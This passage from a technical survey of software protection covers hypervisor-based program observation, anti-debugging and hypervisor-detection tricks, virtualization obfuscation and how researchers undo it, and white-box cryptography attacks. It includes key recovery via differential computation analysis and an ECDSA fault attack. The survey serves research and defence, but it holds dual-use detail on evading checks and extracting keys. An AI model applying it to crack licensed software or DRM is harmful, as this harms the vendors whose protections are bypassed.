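The hypervisor can also intercept particular instructions, such as those that identify the processor or read its clock. *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) describes a malware analyser of the same name that uses several such methods. The analyser sets the trap flag to gain control after every instruction. To catch requests to the operating system, it changes the address the processor jumps to for these requests, so that each one causes a memory fault. It then records the request and sends the processor to the correct address.

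A hypervisor can read registers and pages of memory directly, but to identify programs and files it has to use knowledge of how the operating system arranges its data. Ether gains control whenever Windows switches to another program, then reads that program's name from memory to determine whether to monitor it.

The slowdown depends on how often exits occur. Drakvuf was faster than the two emulators until it had to handle about one event per thousand instructions. Ether's tracing of operating-system requests slowed a virus scan by 0.4% and text editing by 72%. Dinaburg and colleagues recommend Ether's instruction-by-instruction tracing for forensic work but not for real-time use. V2E, which Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues describe, avoids part of the slowdown by recording a run under a hypervisor and replaying it in an emulator for detailed analysis.

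### How programs detect observers

Tools for observing a program leave traces. The survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) notes that debuggers rely on hardware or software features that inevitably change the system in subtle ways. Protected programs check for these changes, but a tool's developer can usually hide a particular change after learning about it.

The simplest way for a program to detect a debugger is to read a value that Windows keeps in the program's memory to record whether one is attached. The program can also query the operating system directly. A debugger can reset the value in memory, and an observer at a lower level can change the operating system's reply. Ether similarly hides the trap flag by intercepting the few instructions that can reveal it and returning the value the flag would have if Ether were not present.

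Programs can also detect a hypervisor by measuring time. *VIC* (2025), a study of game cheating through hypervisors, cites research on two anti-cheat programs that read the processor's clock, execute the CPUID instruction and read the clock again. CPUID reports the processor's make and features, and it takes longer under a hypervisor because it causes an exit. If it takes 100 clock cycles normally and 1,500 with the exit, the hypervisor can subtract 1,400 from the clock before the program reads it. Intel's processors have a setting that adjusts the clock reading automatically.

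The CPUID instruction can also reveal a hypervisor, since many hypervisors identify themselves in its result. The observer can intercept the instruction and return the description of an ordinary processor. Other hardware takes more work to imitate. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) point out in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that VMware always presented the same 1990s Intel chipset, even alongside two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory, a combination that no real computer had.

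Emulators have an additional weakness because their developers have to reproduce the behaviour of every instruction. An x86 instruction can be at most 15 bytes long. Dinaburg and colleagues tested a one-byte instruction with 15 prefix bytes in front of it, which exceeds that limit. A real processor reports an error, but the 2008 version of the emulator QEMU did not. The packer tElock used an undocumented instruction that froze the guest system in QEMU. Developers can fix each error after someone finds it, but they can't easily show that none are left. Ether avoids the problem by running instructions on the real processor.

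A program can also compute a checksum of its own code to detect changes. The toy function's bytes, B8 2A 00 00 00 C3, add up to 421 in decimal. A breakpoint at the start replaces B8 with CC and raises the sum to 441. To hide this, the observer can keep an unmodified copy and redirect the program's reads to it, so that the processor executes the altered bytes but the checksum uses the original ones. Roundy and Miller do this in a version of their instrumentation tool Dyninst. A hypervisor can do the same with separate permissions for reading and executing.

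Vendors have to be more careful with these checks than malware writers, because a false alarm locks out a paying customer. Bania notes that antivirus programs and firewalls also insert their code into other programs, so a commercial protector that would not run when it found foreign code in its memory would fail on many customers' machines. Some vendors accept the risk. *ARAP* (2024), a study of Android apps, notes that legitimate developers can block their apps from running in a virtual environment.

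### The dispute over undetectable hypervisors

Garfinkel and colleagues argue that nobody can make a hypervisor indistinguishable from real hardware. Fixing individual differences doesn't help much, they say, because the differences result from how hypervisors share hardware and achieve good performance. For example, a processor keeps a small store of recently used memory translations, and a hypervisor uses some of it. Their program measures the size of this store twice, the second time while repeatedly triggering exits. The second result is smaller under a hypervisor.

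Adjusting the clock doesn't hide every delay either. A program can run two loops on separate processors, one counting CPUID instructions and the other counting instructions that do nothing. Only CPUID causes exits to the hypervisor, so the ratio between the counts changes under a hypervisor, and the program can detect this without reading a clock. To hide all such differences, the observer would have to simulate the hardware cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 25,000 times, which turns one second into about seven hours. A program with a network connection could detect that immediately by checking a remote clock.

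Dinaburg and colleagues formally define the transparency that Ether is meant to achieve. Let T(P, E) be the trace of program P in environment E, and let A be the same environment with an analyser added. The analyser is transparent if T(P, E) = T(P, A) for every program P. They derive five requirements from this definition. The analyser must have more privilege than the program, and it must be able to intercept any attempt to see the analyser's side effects. Instructions must give the same results as they would without the analyser, errors must lead to the same outcome, and clocks must show the same time.

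These requirements define transparency but don't prove that Ether achieves it, and Dinaburg and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short in places. Ether can't control clocks outside the machine, and Intel's processors at the time cleared the store of memory translations on every exit, which a program could detect. They also aimed to hide only Ether, not the presence of a hypervisor. In their tests, Ether exposed a known piece of the original code in all 15 packed samples. This is good evidence that the packers of 2008 did not detect Ether, but a packer written with Ether in mind might have. Other researchers later built a tool that detected Ether from inside the guest, without an outside clock.

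Later results fit the same pattern. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* reports timing and caching tests that detected all 31 public malware-analysis services they were tried on. But when the developers of HyperDbg, a hypervisor-based debugger, tested it against 13 packers and protectors, none detected it. The same products detected other debuggers at an average rate of 44%. The two findings are compatible because the first used tests designed to expose hypervisors, while the second used the checks that the packers contained.

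HyperDbg's developers have since added HyperEvade, a layer that hides more of these signs. *Invisible Hypervisors*, the abstract of a 2026 FOSDEM talk, describes it as intercepting revealing instructions, adjusting clocks and concealing identifiers. According to the slides, however, "100% transparency is not yet feasible".

*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (Guri, 2025) offers a proof that no hypervisor can leave both the behaviour and the timing of every program unchanged. If one could, a second copy could run inside the first without any slowdown, a third inside the second, and so on without limit. But every copy needs at least some amount of memory μ, so a machine with memory M has room for at most M/μ copies. If each copy needed 100 MB, a machine with 16 GB could hold at most 160. The next copy would either fail to start or force the hypervisor to spend time disguising the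 shortage, and a program could detect either one.

The proof has limited relevance to software protection because Guri compares a machine with a hypervisor to the same machine without one. A commercial program usually has no earlier measurement of the customer's PC, so it has to distinguish small differences in memory or timing caused by an observer from those caused by unfamiliar hardware. A hypervisor may also be there for ordinary reasons. Garfinkel and colleagues and Dinaburg and colleagues both expected virtualization to become so common that detecting it would be weak evidence that anyone was analysing the program. *VIC* similarly distinguishes detecting a hypervisor from detecting one that is inspecting its guest.

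### Checks on the attacker's machine

Garfinkel and colleagues consider only observers that try to pass a program's checks. They explicitly exclude observers that modify the program to disable the checks, because that requires knowing about the checks in advance. This limit is reasonable for malware analysts who have to process thousands of unfamiliar samples automatically, but it is less relevant to an attacker who has one commercial program and plenty of time.

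An attacker who owns the machine can let the program detect the observer and stop, then find out why. The check's instructions ran on that machine, so a trace can record them like any others. The attacker can look for the point where the check made the program stop, then change the measurement, the comparison or the branch that followed. A program can therefore detect a hypervisor with complete accuracy and still fail to keep its code secret. In 2026, attackers used a hypervisor to bypass Denuvo, a protection system for games.

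Vendors can make this work much harder. They can scatter hundreds of checks through a program, have some verify others, and delay the response so that its cause is hard to find. They can also make decryption depend on the results of the checks. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which presents a reverse-engineering benchmark for AI agents, describes a protection that tries to take the exclusive control of the program that a debugger would need, which fails if a debugger is already attached. The protection uses the result to calculate the decryption key, so skipping the check produces the wrong key. A separate process destroys the master key if it detects a debugger later, and the program stops working if someone shuts that process down.

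This works considerably better than reading a flag, especially against ordinary debuggers. But the operating system enforces the exclusive control, and a hypervisor or emulator runs beneath the operating system and doesn't need to attach as a debugger. The correct result must also be obtainable on every customer's machine, unlike the folder names that the spyware Gauss needed for its key. An attacker who understands this protection can find out which result the key calculation needs and supply it.

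### Checks made by a server

An attacker who owns the local machine still can't edit a remote server's code or clock. A hypervisor can hide a delay from the program, but the program's reply will still reach the server late. The server can then ban the account or withhold the key to the next part of the program, which limits the attacker's attempts.

A late reply doesn't prove that someone is watching the program, because a slow PC or a poor connection could cause one too. The attacker also controls the program that reports on the customer's machine. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the code it is running, would give the vendor better evidence. Without it, an attacker may be able to keep delays small by recording the run and analysing it later. Even if the server correctly identifies an observer, it can only protect code it has not yet released.

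## Programs translated into a private instruction set

An attacker who gets past a program's checks and records a complete run still has to make sense of the recording. The third premise is that what the owner observes is enough to read, copy or alter the program. Virtualization obfuscation is designed to make that premise false. The vendor's protection tool translates sensitive functions from machine code into a private instruction set and adds a custom interpreter to run them. Researchers often call this interpreter a virtual machine, but it is unrelated to the hypervisors that attackers use to observe programs. Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2022) note in *Loki* that the commercial protectors VMProtect and Themida rely heavily on this method, as does most copy protection for games.

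### A function in bytecode

Suppose a function returns (x + 3) × 2. Normally it would compile to a few machine instructions that anyone with a disassembler could read. The protection tool writes it in bytecode instead, which consists of instructions for the interpreter. In this toy language, the interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, where it can only add or remove values at the top. The function takes five instructions:

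| Instruction | Stack afterwards, if x is 5 | Bytes in copy A | Bytes in copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push x | 5 | 71 | 2C |
| Push 3 | 5, 3 | 0C 03 | E5 03 |
| Add | 8 | 9E | 71 |
| Push 2 | 8, 2 | 0C 02 | E5 02 |
| Multiply | 16 | 44 | 0C |

The interpreter runs them in a loop:

1. It reads the byte at its current position in the bytecode.
2. It looks the byte up in a table to find the matching handler, a short routine of ordinary machine code that performs one operation.
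3. It runs the handler. The one for "add" takes the top two values off the stack and puts their sum back.
4. It moves to the next instruction and starts again. At the end of the bytecode, it returns the value on top of the stack.

The protection tool chooses the encoding at random for each copy. The byte 71 means "push x" in copy A and "add" in copy B, so an attacker who has worked out the table for one copy can't use it directly on the other.

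Unpacking tools that follow the write-then-execute rule don't help here, because the interpreter only reads the bytecode as data. As Rolles notes in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009), the protection tool permanently destroys the original machine code, so it never reappears during the run. The interpreter's own instructions still have to be unencrypted, though, and together with the bytecode they give the attacker the whole function, but in an unfamiliar language.

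The trace of a run is also very long. Schloegel and colleagues protected five cryptographic algorithms with VMProtect's fastest setting. On average, a run executed 46,591 handlers of about 69 instructions each, or roughly three million instructions. The same few handlers appear over and over, and an analyst stepping through them in a debugger mostly sees the interpreter fetching its next instruction.

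Protection tools add further obstacles. VMProtect put meaningless instructions between the useful ones in each handler and scrambled the constants in the bytecode. Its language also had very few operations. It had no instruction for AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1. Instead, it computed a AND b as NOR(NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b)), where NOR gives 1 only when both bits are 0.

### Disguised arithmetic

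A handler that adds two numbers is easy to recognise if it contains an ordinary addition. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic hides the addition by combining arithmetic with operations on individual bits. One common identity is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y).

XOR adds each pair of bits without carrying. AND finds the places where both bits are 1, which produce a carry, and multiplying by 2 moves each carry one place to the left. With x = 5 (101 in binary) and y = 3 (011), XOR gives 110, or 6, and AND gives 001, or 1. The result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which equals 5 + 3.

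The tool can then disguise parts of the new expression. Since x XOR y equals (x OR y) − (x AND y), the same sum becomes (x OR y) − (x AND y) + 2 × (x AND y), which is 7 − 1 + 2 = 8 for the same numbers. After twenty or thirty replacements, the expression can be thousands of characters long. Finding the shortest equivalent of such an expression is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Many expressions are still easy to simplify, especially if the tool built them from a short list of rules.

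### Translating the bytecode back

The interpreter must contain a handler for every instruction in the bytecode, so an attacker who understands the handlers can translate the program back. Rolles did this for VMProtect. Its bytecode languages were random variations on a template, with different encodings but the same basic operations. A skilled engineer could therefore study the interpreter once, then write a tool to recognise the handlers in other copies. VMProtect's commercial version mixed meaningless instructions into each handler but left the useful ones unchanged, so a text-pattern search was enough to identify them.

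With the handlers identified, the bytecode can be treated like any other program that needs compiling. The toy function becomes a list of assignments:

a = x; b = 3; c = a + b; d = 2; e = c × d

Replacing each name with its value leaves e = (x + 3) × 2. Compilers routinely make such substitutions to speed up programs. In one of Rolles's examples, 16 lines of stack operations and additions shrank to a single statement that subtracts 84 from a register. A longer block became almost identical to the original, unprotected machine code.

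These are worked examples, and Rolles gives no success rate over many programs. They do show that a random encoding adds little protection once someone has understood the template. The method mainly requires an expert's time, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each protection product and perhaps for each major redesign.

### Simplifying a recorded run

Later methods avoid studying the interpreter. They rely on most of its work being the same whatever the input. Whether x is 5 or 500, the interpreter in the toy example reads 71, looks it up and moves on. Only a few instructions handle values that depend on x.

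In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (2015), Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues find these instructions with taint analysis, which marks the program's inputs and every value computed from them. They also work backwards from the outputs to find what influenced them. They then simplify the trace repeatedly. They replace any calculation that always gave the same value with that value, turn jumps through a table into direct jumps, and delete instructions whose results the program never uses.

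This can remove too much. Suppose the trace records a program computing the factorial of 3. The result starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 1, 2 and 3. All of these are constants in the trace, so a naive tool would reduce the program to one that outputs 6. That is correct for this run but loses the method for computing a factorial. Yadegari and colleagues avoid this mistake by restricting how far constants carry past a branch that depends on the input, such as the test that ends the loop.

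The method was tested on 11 programs, mostly malware, protected with four commercial tools. A control-flow graph, which shows the blocks of code and the jumps between them, was drawn for each program. The similarity of two graphs was scored as 1 − δ/(|G₁| + |G₂|), where δ is the number of blocks and jumps that must be added or deleted to turn one graph into the other, and |G| is the total number of blocks and jumps in a graph. Two graphs of size 50 that differ by 10 edits would score 90%.

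| Protection tool | Average similarity to the original, protected | Average similarity to the original, after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 23.0% | 86.6% |
| EXECryptor | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| Themida | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| VMProtect | 16.9% | 81.2% |

The Themida figures leave out two programs on which the tracing tool crashed. The lowest score was 46.4%, for a compression program protected with VMProtect. Nesting interpreters made little difference, and four programs with two or three layers still scored 81% to 88%. The largest trace had 56.6 million instructions and took about 79 minutes to simplify.

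A similar graph helps an analyst understand a program, but it doesn't guarantee that the recovered code would run correctly. In *Symbolic deobfuscation*, Salwan, Bardin and Potet (2018) set the stricter goal of producing a working program without the interpreter. They use symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and records what the program does to it as a formula. Anything that doesn't depend on the input becomes a number. For the toy function, the fetching and looking up disappear and the formula (x + 3) × 2 remains. Their tool then compiles the formula into new machine code.

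The researchers protected 20 hash functions with 46 settings of Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool, to make 920 samples. Each recovered program produced the same outputs as its protected version on more than 4,000 inputs. Protection had made the programs six times larger on average, but the recovered versions were about 30% smaller than the originals. Recovery took less than five seconds for about 80% of the samples and 70 minutes for the hardest.

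They also tried the Tigress Challenge, a public set of 35 protected programs, of which only the five easiest had a known solution. Their tool solved 25, including one whose trace it reduced from 140 million instructions to 320. The other ten generate machine code as they run, which the tool didn't support.

These results are excellent, but the programs tested suited the method. The hash functions in the study had only one or two possible paths, and Salwan and colleagues guarantee complete recovery only for programs with few paths, perhaps fewer than 100. The program also mustn't use its input to decide which memory address to read, which ordinary software often does. Salwan and colleagues argue that vendors typically use this protection for small hash-like functions. *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018), a summary from Quarkslab, where Salwan worked, acknowledges that the restriction on paths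 may be a serious limitation for other programs, such as malware.

### Paths the run did not take

The attacker can find paths missing from a trace by collecting the conditions at each branch and using a solver to compute an input that changes the outcome. If the toy program runs special code when (x + 3) × 2 is greater than 100, the solver can return x = 48, and a second run with that input will show the missing code.

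The number of paths can grow too fast to explore them all. With n independent branches there are up to 2ⁿ paths, so 30 branches allow more than a billion. Obfuscation also makes each condition harder to solve, but simplifying the trace first can help. Yadegari and colleagues found that their solver often ran out of time or memory on the original trace but succeeded on the simplified one.

A vendor can write conditions that solvers can't handle. If code runs only when the hash of x equals a stored value, as with the Gauss payload, the solver would have to reverse the hash. This doesn't protect the features customers use every day, because the attacker can trigger those too.

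Another defence is to make the interpreter's own bookkeeping depend on the input, so that taint analysis can no longer separate it from the original program's computation. Nesting interpreters is simpler, but it slows the program. Salwan and colleagues found that the hash function MD5 ran about 10 times slower with one interpreter, 100 times with two and 6,800 times with three. They undid two levels on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and three on a rented server.

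### Learning operations from their results

Disguised arithmetic is hard to simplify because the expression is so long, but an attacker can ignore the expression and look only at what it computes. Suppose a handler turns 2 and 2 into 4, 10 and 13 into 23, and 16 and 3 into 19. Addition fits all three samples, while multiplication fits only the first. This approach is called program synthesis, and it doesn't depend on how many instructions the handler contains.

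*Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) automated it with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The tool builds candidate expressions piece by piece and tries them on sample inputs. It spends most of its time on partial expressions that have led to outputs close to the right ones.

In a test on 500 random expressions disguised with Tigress, Syntia found a match for 448 in one run and 489 after several more, at about four seconds per expression. It also worked on code from a commercial DRM system, where other researchers had found eight lines of arithmetic on a single byte. Syntia took four seconds to find that those lines compute x XOR 92.

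Syntia identified 190 of 196 arithmetic and logical handlers in VMProtect in the first run and four more in later runs. In Themida's default setting it identified 34 of 36, even though the handlers averaged 258 instructions. An attacker who knows what a handler does also knows what it does everywhere else the program uses it.

Syntia explained only 2,482 of the 12,577 segments in the VMProtect trace, or 19.7%. The rest mostly moved values on the stack or decided which instruction came next. An attacker would need to combine synthesis with another method to see how the operations fit together.

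An expression can match the original code on every sampled input and still differ on others. Blazytko and colleagues mention that Syntia sometimes confused two kinds of right shift, which give different results only for negative numbers. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) criticises the Syntia study for leaving open how correct the results are and how much they depend on the time allowed. For short expressions, an attacker can check a guess by using a solver to search for an input on which the guess and the original code differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two are equivalent.

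### A defence built for these attacks

Most of these results concern protection tools not designed to withstand automated analysis. Schloegel and colleagues, including several of Syntia's developers, built Loki to resist all of these methods at once. It makes three main changes to the handlers.

Loki puts three to five operations into every handler and runs all of them each time. A key k in the bytecode selects the result that counts. For two operations, the handler computes

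f(x, y, k) = e₀(k) × (x + y) + e₁(k) × (x − y),

where e₀ and e₁ are 1 for their own key and 0 for the other valid keys. With x = 5, y = 3 and the key for addition, the result is 1 × 8 + 0 × 2 = 8. Both operations depend on the input and contribute to the formula, so taint analysis can't discard the unused one.

Loki also chains operations together, so one handler might compute (x + y) × (x XOR c) in one step. This makes synthesis harder because the number of candidate expressions grows exponentially with the number of operations. With three variables and six operations to choose from, there are 3² × 6 = 54 expressions with one operation, 3⁴ × 6³ = 17,496 with three, and 3⁵ × 6⁴ = 314,928 with four. In a separate test, Syntia found only about half of the random expressions with three operations.

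Loki disguises its arithmetic with rules drawn from a database of 843,467 expressions checked by a solver. In a sample of 7,000 handlers, it produced 5,482 different disguises, compared with 16 for Tigress, which an attacker could undo with 16 extra rules.

The tests gave the attacker the location of every handler, its inputs and the value of the key, with an hour for each task:

| Attack | Loki | Tigress |
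|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed by taint analysis | 18% | 45% |
| Handlers simplified by symbolic execution | 18% | 31% |
| Operations recovered by Syntia | 19% | 68% |

The instructions that taint analysis removed from Loki were only bookkeeping. Each test also left out some of Loki's protection, so the full design may perform better than it did in these tests. But Schloegel and colleagues tested only automated tools. They acknowledge that human analysts usually break obfuscation eventually, and they had no good way to measure how long Loki would delay them. The prototype also had to unroll loops before it could protect them.

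Loki made the five cryptographic algorithms 301 to 482 times slower. VMProtect made them 1,321 to 15,411 times slower, depending on the algorithm and setting, so such slowdowns are evidently acceptable for small pieces of code. Applying Loki to the function that decrypts DVD keys in the media player VLC raised the function's running time from about 3 microseconds to just under a millisecond, which no viewer would notice. The same slowdown across a whole video player would make it unusable. Vendors therefore protect only the most sensitive functions, and Rolles notes that an analyst can usually guess which ones they are.

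Loki is good evidence that an attacker who sees every instruction can still fail to recover the original code automatically, at least with the tools of 2022. *XuanJia* (2026) presents another obfuscator of this kind for compiled programs. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an attack on VMProtect 3.5, whose advanced edition has no central loop because each handler leads directly to the next. Tools that look for the loop fail on that edition, so the attack identifies the basic operation in each handler and tracks only those operations.

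### Attacks that need no understanding

Virtualization does not prevent copying, because a copied file includes the bytecode and its interpreter. A competitor may even be able to copy a protected function and its interpreter out of one program and call the function from another. The Loki tests excluded this kind of reuse by requiring the attacker to produce a simpler version of the code.

Changing a single result can be nearly as easy. When the interpreter finishes, it writes its results to the processor's registers and returns to ordinary machine code. If a protected licence check returns 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, the attacker can change the 0 to 1 afterwards without studying the thousands of instructions that produced it. In the one-time password app described earlier, virtualizing the PIN check would achieve little if the code that acts on the result were ordinary machine code. The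 vendor could put that code into bytecode as well, or have the check return a value that the program needs later, such as part of a decryption key.

Editing the bytecode itself takes more work. Blazytko and colleagues describe bytecode blinding, in which each handler unscrambles its instruction with a running key and then updates the key for the next one. Changing one instruction garbles every later instruction unless the attacker re-encodes them, which requires the unscrambling routine from every handler involved.

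Virtualization also leaves a program's data exposed. A protected function that decrypts a film must pass the decrypted pictures to the rest of the player, where the attacker can collect them. A cryptographic key is also at risk, because a handler that combines the key with the data normally receives both values as inputs. An attacker who records the inputs of every handler may find the key among them without translating any of the bytecode.

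## Hiding the key in the program, and computing without decrypting

Ordinary encryption code has to load its key into memory, so an attacker who records every value a program uses will record the key too. Cryptographers have looked for ways to avoid this. A white-box cipher is encryption code designed to hide its key from someone who can inspect it as it runs. Provably secure obfuscation would extend this protection to whole programs, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. If these methods were efficient and secure, there would be much less reason to accept the first premise, that code must appear unencrypted on the user's machine.

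### A cipher made of tables

AES turns one 16-byte block into another. In principle, a developer could hide a fixed key perfectly by listing the result for every possible block and shipping the list without the key, but the list would have 2¹²⁸ entries. In the first white-box version of AES, published in 2002, Stanley Chow and colleagues instead split the cipher into many small steps, gave each step its own lookup table, and mixed the key into the tables.

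A miniature version with the numbers 0 to 3 shows the method. One step of AES combines a piece of data with a piece of the key using XOR, then looks up the result in a public table S. Suppose S turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the key is 1. The developer can merge the two operations into one table:

| Input x | Merged table, S(x XOR 1) | Merged table with encoded outputs |
|---|---|---|
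| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The key doesn't appear in the merged table, but it is easy to work out. Input 0 gives 0, and S gives 0 only for 1, so the key must be 1. To prevent this, Chow and colleagues relabelled the outputs at random and made the next table in the sequence undo the relabelling before applying its own operation. In the last column, 0 has become 3, 1 has stayed 1, 2 has become 0, and 3 has become 2. Any other key could produce the same column with a different relabelling, so an attacker can't learn anything about the key from this table alone.

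But the attacker has all the tables, and each table's relabelling has to match the next one's. In 2004, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi used these relationships to recover the key in about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) steps, which a PC can do easily. Cryptographers proposed several repaired designs, but other cryptographers broke them.

### Finding the key from memory accesses

The 2004 attack depended on knowing the design, which a commercial vendor could keep secret. In 2016, Joppe Bos and colleagues introduced differential computation analysis, which needs very little knowledge of the design. It works in four steps:

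1. The attacker encrypts many random blocks and records the values the program reads and writes in memory, using instrumentation of the kind that produces execution traces.
2. The attacker guesses one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. For each recorded run, the attacker calculates one bit that standard AES would produce early in the encryption if the guess were right.
3. The attacker sorts the runs into two groups according to whether this predicted bit is 1 or 0.
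4. For each moment t in the recording, the attacker compares the groups' average readings.

For a key guess k, the comparison is

Δₖ(t) = average reading when the predicted bit is 1 − average reading when it is 0.

A wrong guess sorts the runs almost at random, so the difference stays close to zero. With the right guess, one bit in memory might be 1 in 75% of the runs in the first group and 25% of those in the second, a difference of 0.5. The attacker repeats this for each of the 16 key bytes, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Trying whole keys would take up to 2¹²⁸ guesses.

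Randomly relabelling the values in small tables does not reliably hide the connection between the predicted bit and the recorded one. When the 16 possible four-bit values are randomly relabelled, a chosen bit of the new label is statistically independent of a chosen bit of the original in only 4,900 of 12,870 equally likely cases, or 38%. In the rest, the two bits are correlated, and an attacker can find the correlation. Bos and colleagues needed fewer than 100 recorded runs to recover the key from some public implementations.

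Designers can split every sensitive value into several random parts, so that no single reading is correlated with the original value. Attackers then look for combinations of readings that are correlated with it. The splitting needs fresh random numbers, and an attacker who owns the machine can replace their source with one that always returns the same number. The program can instead calculate random-looking numbers from its input, but the attacker can find that calculation and switch it off.

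A white-box attacker can also change values in memory while the cipher runs, according to *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021). In a fault attack, the attacker changes one value partway through an encryption and works out key bytes from how the output changes.

### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests have tested these designs in public. Designers post source code that contains a hidden key, and anyone may try to extract it. The 2017 contest had generous limits of 50 MB of source code and one second per run, when ordinary AES takes far less than a millisecond. Slides by Treff for a 2019 workshop give the results. There were 94 entries, one of them invalid, and attackers broke them all. Only 13 earned points, which required surviving at least a day. The strongest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, lasted 28 days, and the runner-up lasted 12.

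Treff distinguishes entries that automated tools can break from those that need manual work first. An attacker might have to remove false randomness, a custom interpreter or duplicate cipher rounds before differential computation analysis succeeds.

Biryukov and Udovenko also won the 2019 WhibOx contest, with 3,308 points against 728 for the next entrant. Researchers later broke the three winning implementations by analysing how each intermediate value depended on earlier ones.

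The 2021 contest used ECDSA, a widely used digital signature algorithm, and attackers broke every entry within two days. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, describe attacks and designs from that contest. ECDSA is particularly hard to protect because each signature needs a new secret number k. If h is the number that represents the message, d is the signing key and r is a number calculated from k, the second half of the signature is

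s = (h + r × d) / k,

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Suppose the program has already chosen k, and the attacker then replaces h with another value. Comparing the result with an undisturbed run gives two signatures with the same k:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r.

With the prime 11 and r = 5, suppose h₁ = 4 gives s₁ = 4 and h₂ = 9 gives s₂ = 1. Then, modulo 11, k = −5/3 = 2 and d = (8 − 4)/5 = 3. The attacker has recovered the signing key, d, with two runs and simple arithmetic. WhibOx set the ECDSA task again in 2024.

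*How Not to Protect Your IP* reports failures in industry similar to those of the contest entries, even though commercial vendors, unlike contestants, can hide how their products work and replace keys regularly. The paper examines engineering tools that decrypt circuit designs for customers who are not supposed to read them. The researchers recovered the secret keys from several major vendors' tools, some of which used white-box methods.

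### Using the routine without learning its key

An attacker may not need to extract the key. In code lifting, the attacker copies the whole white-box routine into another program and calls it from there. For example, a decryption routine copied from a film player still decrypts films.

*How Not to Protect Your IP* treats preventing key extraction and preventing code lifting as separate goals. A designer can make lifting less convenient by making the tables very large. A 20 MB routine is more than a million times the size of a 16-byte key, but it is still smaller than many phone apps. The designer can also make the routine accept only data that has been scrambled elsewhere in the program, so that the attacker has to copy the scrambling code too.

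Code lifting is harmless if people gain nothing they shouldn't from running the routine. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) gives the example of a message authentication code, a tag that proves who sent a message. Normally, checking a tag takes the same key as creating one, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. If a white-box routine could check tags without revealing the key, its owner could publish it, letting anyone verify messages while only the owner could create valid tags. This would turn the message authentication code into a digital signature, which is a much more ambitious goal than making a key hard to find.

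### Why no obfuscator can protect every program

Provably secure obfuscation would be a more general solution, since a vendor could apply it to a cipher, a licence check or an entire algorithm. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues exactly defined ideal obfuscation and proved that no method can achieve it for every program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) is the journal version of that work.

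The ideal is a virtual black box. An attacker who has the obfuscated code should learn no more than someone who can only send inputs to the program and read its answers. Let O(P) be the obfuscated form of program P, and let A be any efficient attacker who studies O(P) and then answers a yes-or-no question about P. The definition requires an efficient simulator S that has no code, only access to P's answers, and does almost equally well:

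| Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S with access to P = yes] | is negligible.

Barak and colleagues constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect in this sense. A simplified version contains two random 128-bit numbers, a and b, and a secret. It has two modes:

- **Mode 1** takes a number. If the number is a, the program returns b. Otherwise it returns 0.
- **Mode 2** takes another program, runs it in mode 1 on the number a, and checks the answer. If the answer is b, mode 2 returns the secret. Otherwise it returns 0.

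Someone who sees only the answers must guess a 128-bit number to get anything other than 0. Mode 1 returns 0 unless they guess a, and mode 2 returns 0 unless they write a program that gives b in response to a.

Someone with the obfuscated program can run it in mode 2 and give it a copy of itself as input. Obfuscation must preserve what the program does, so the copy responds to a with b, and the program returns the secret. Scrambling the code further doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to understand it. The full proof also covers circuits, whose fixed input size is too small to hold their own description, by having the attacker feed in the circuit piece by piece in encrypted form.

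The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but not one that works on a particular program. No vendor would ship the two-mode program used in the proof. Barak and colleagues also constructed artificial ciphers that are secure when the attacker sees only their answers but insecure in any white-box form. No tool can therefore safely convert every secure cipher to white-box form, but the theorem leaves open whether AES has a secure one.

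### A password check that hides its password

Some simple programs can meet the black-box standard. One example is a program that accepts one password and rejects everything else. The developer picks a random value r, hashes it together with the password, and stores only r and the resulting hash. The program then hashes r with whatever the user types and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. The owner of the machine can read every instruction but can't reverse the hash, so the best attack is to guess passwords. The owner could do that at the login screen anyway, so the code reveals nothing extra. This holds if the hash behaves like an ideal random function, which is a standard simplifying assumption.

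The strength depends on the password. An eight-digit PIN has 100 million possibilities, which a PC can try in seconds. Twelve random characters from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard would take about 7,500 years on average to guess, at a trillion tries a second.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), that avoids their impossibility result. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same answer to every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated program came from. For example, iO would hide whether the developer wrote (x + 3) × 2 or 2x + 6, provided both were padded to the same size.

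This might seem useless to a vendor who wants to hide what a program contains. It can hide a secret, though, if another program behaves identically and doesn't contain the secret. Let G be a generator that stretches a 128-bit number into a random-looking 256-bit one. A program stores a number y and returns a secret message for any input x where G(x) = y. The argument that obfuscation hides the message has three steps:

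1. Suppose the developer chose y completely at random. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so almost certainly no input gives y.
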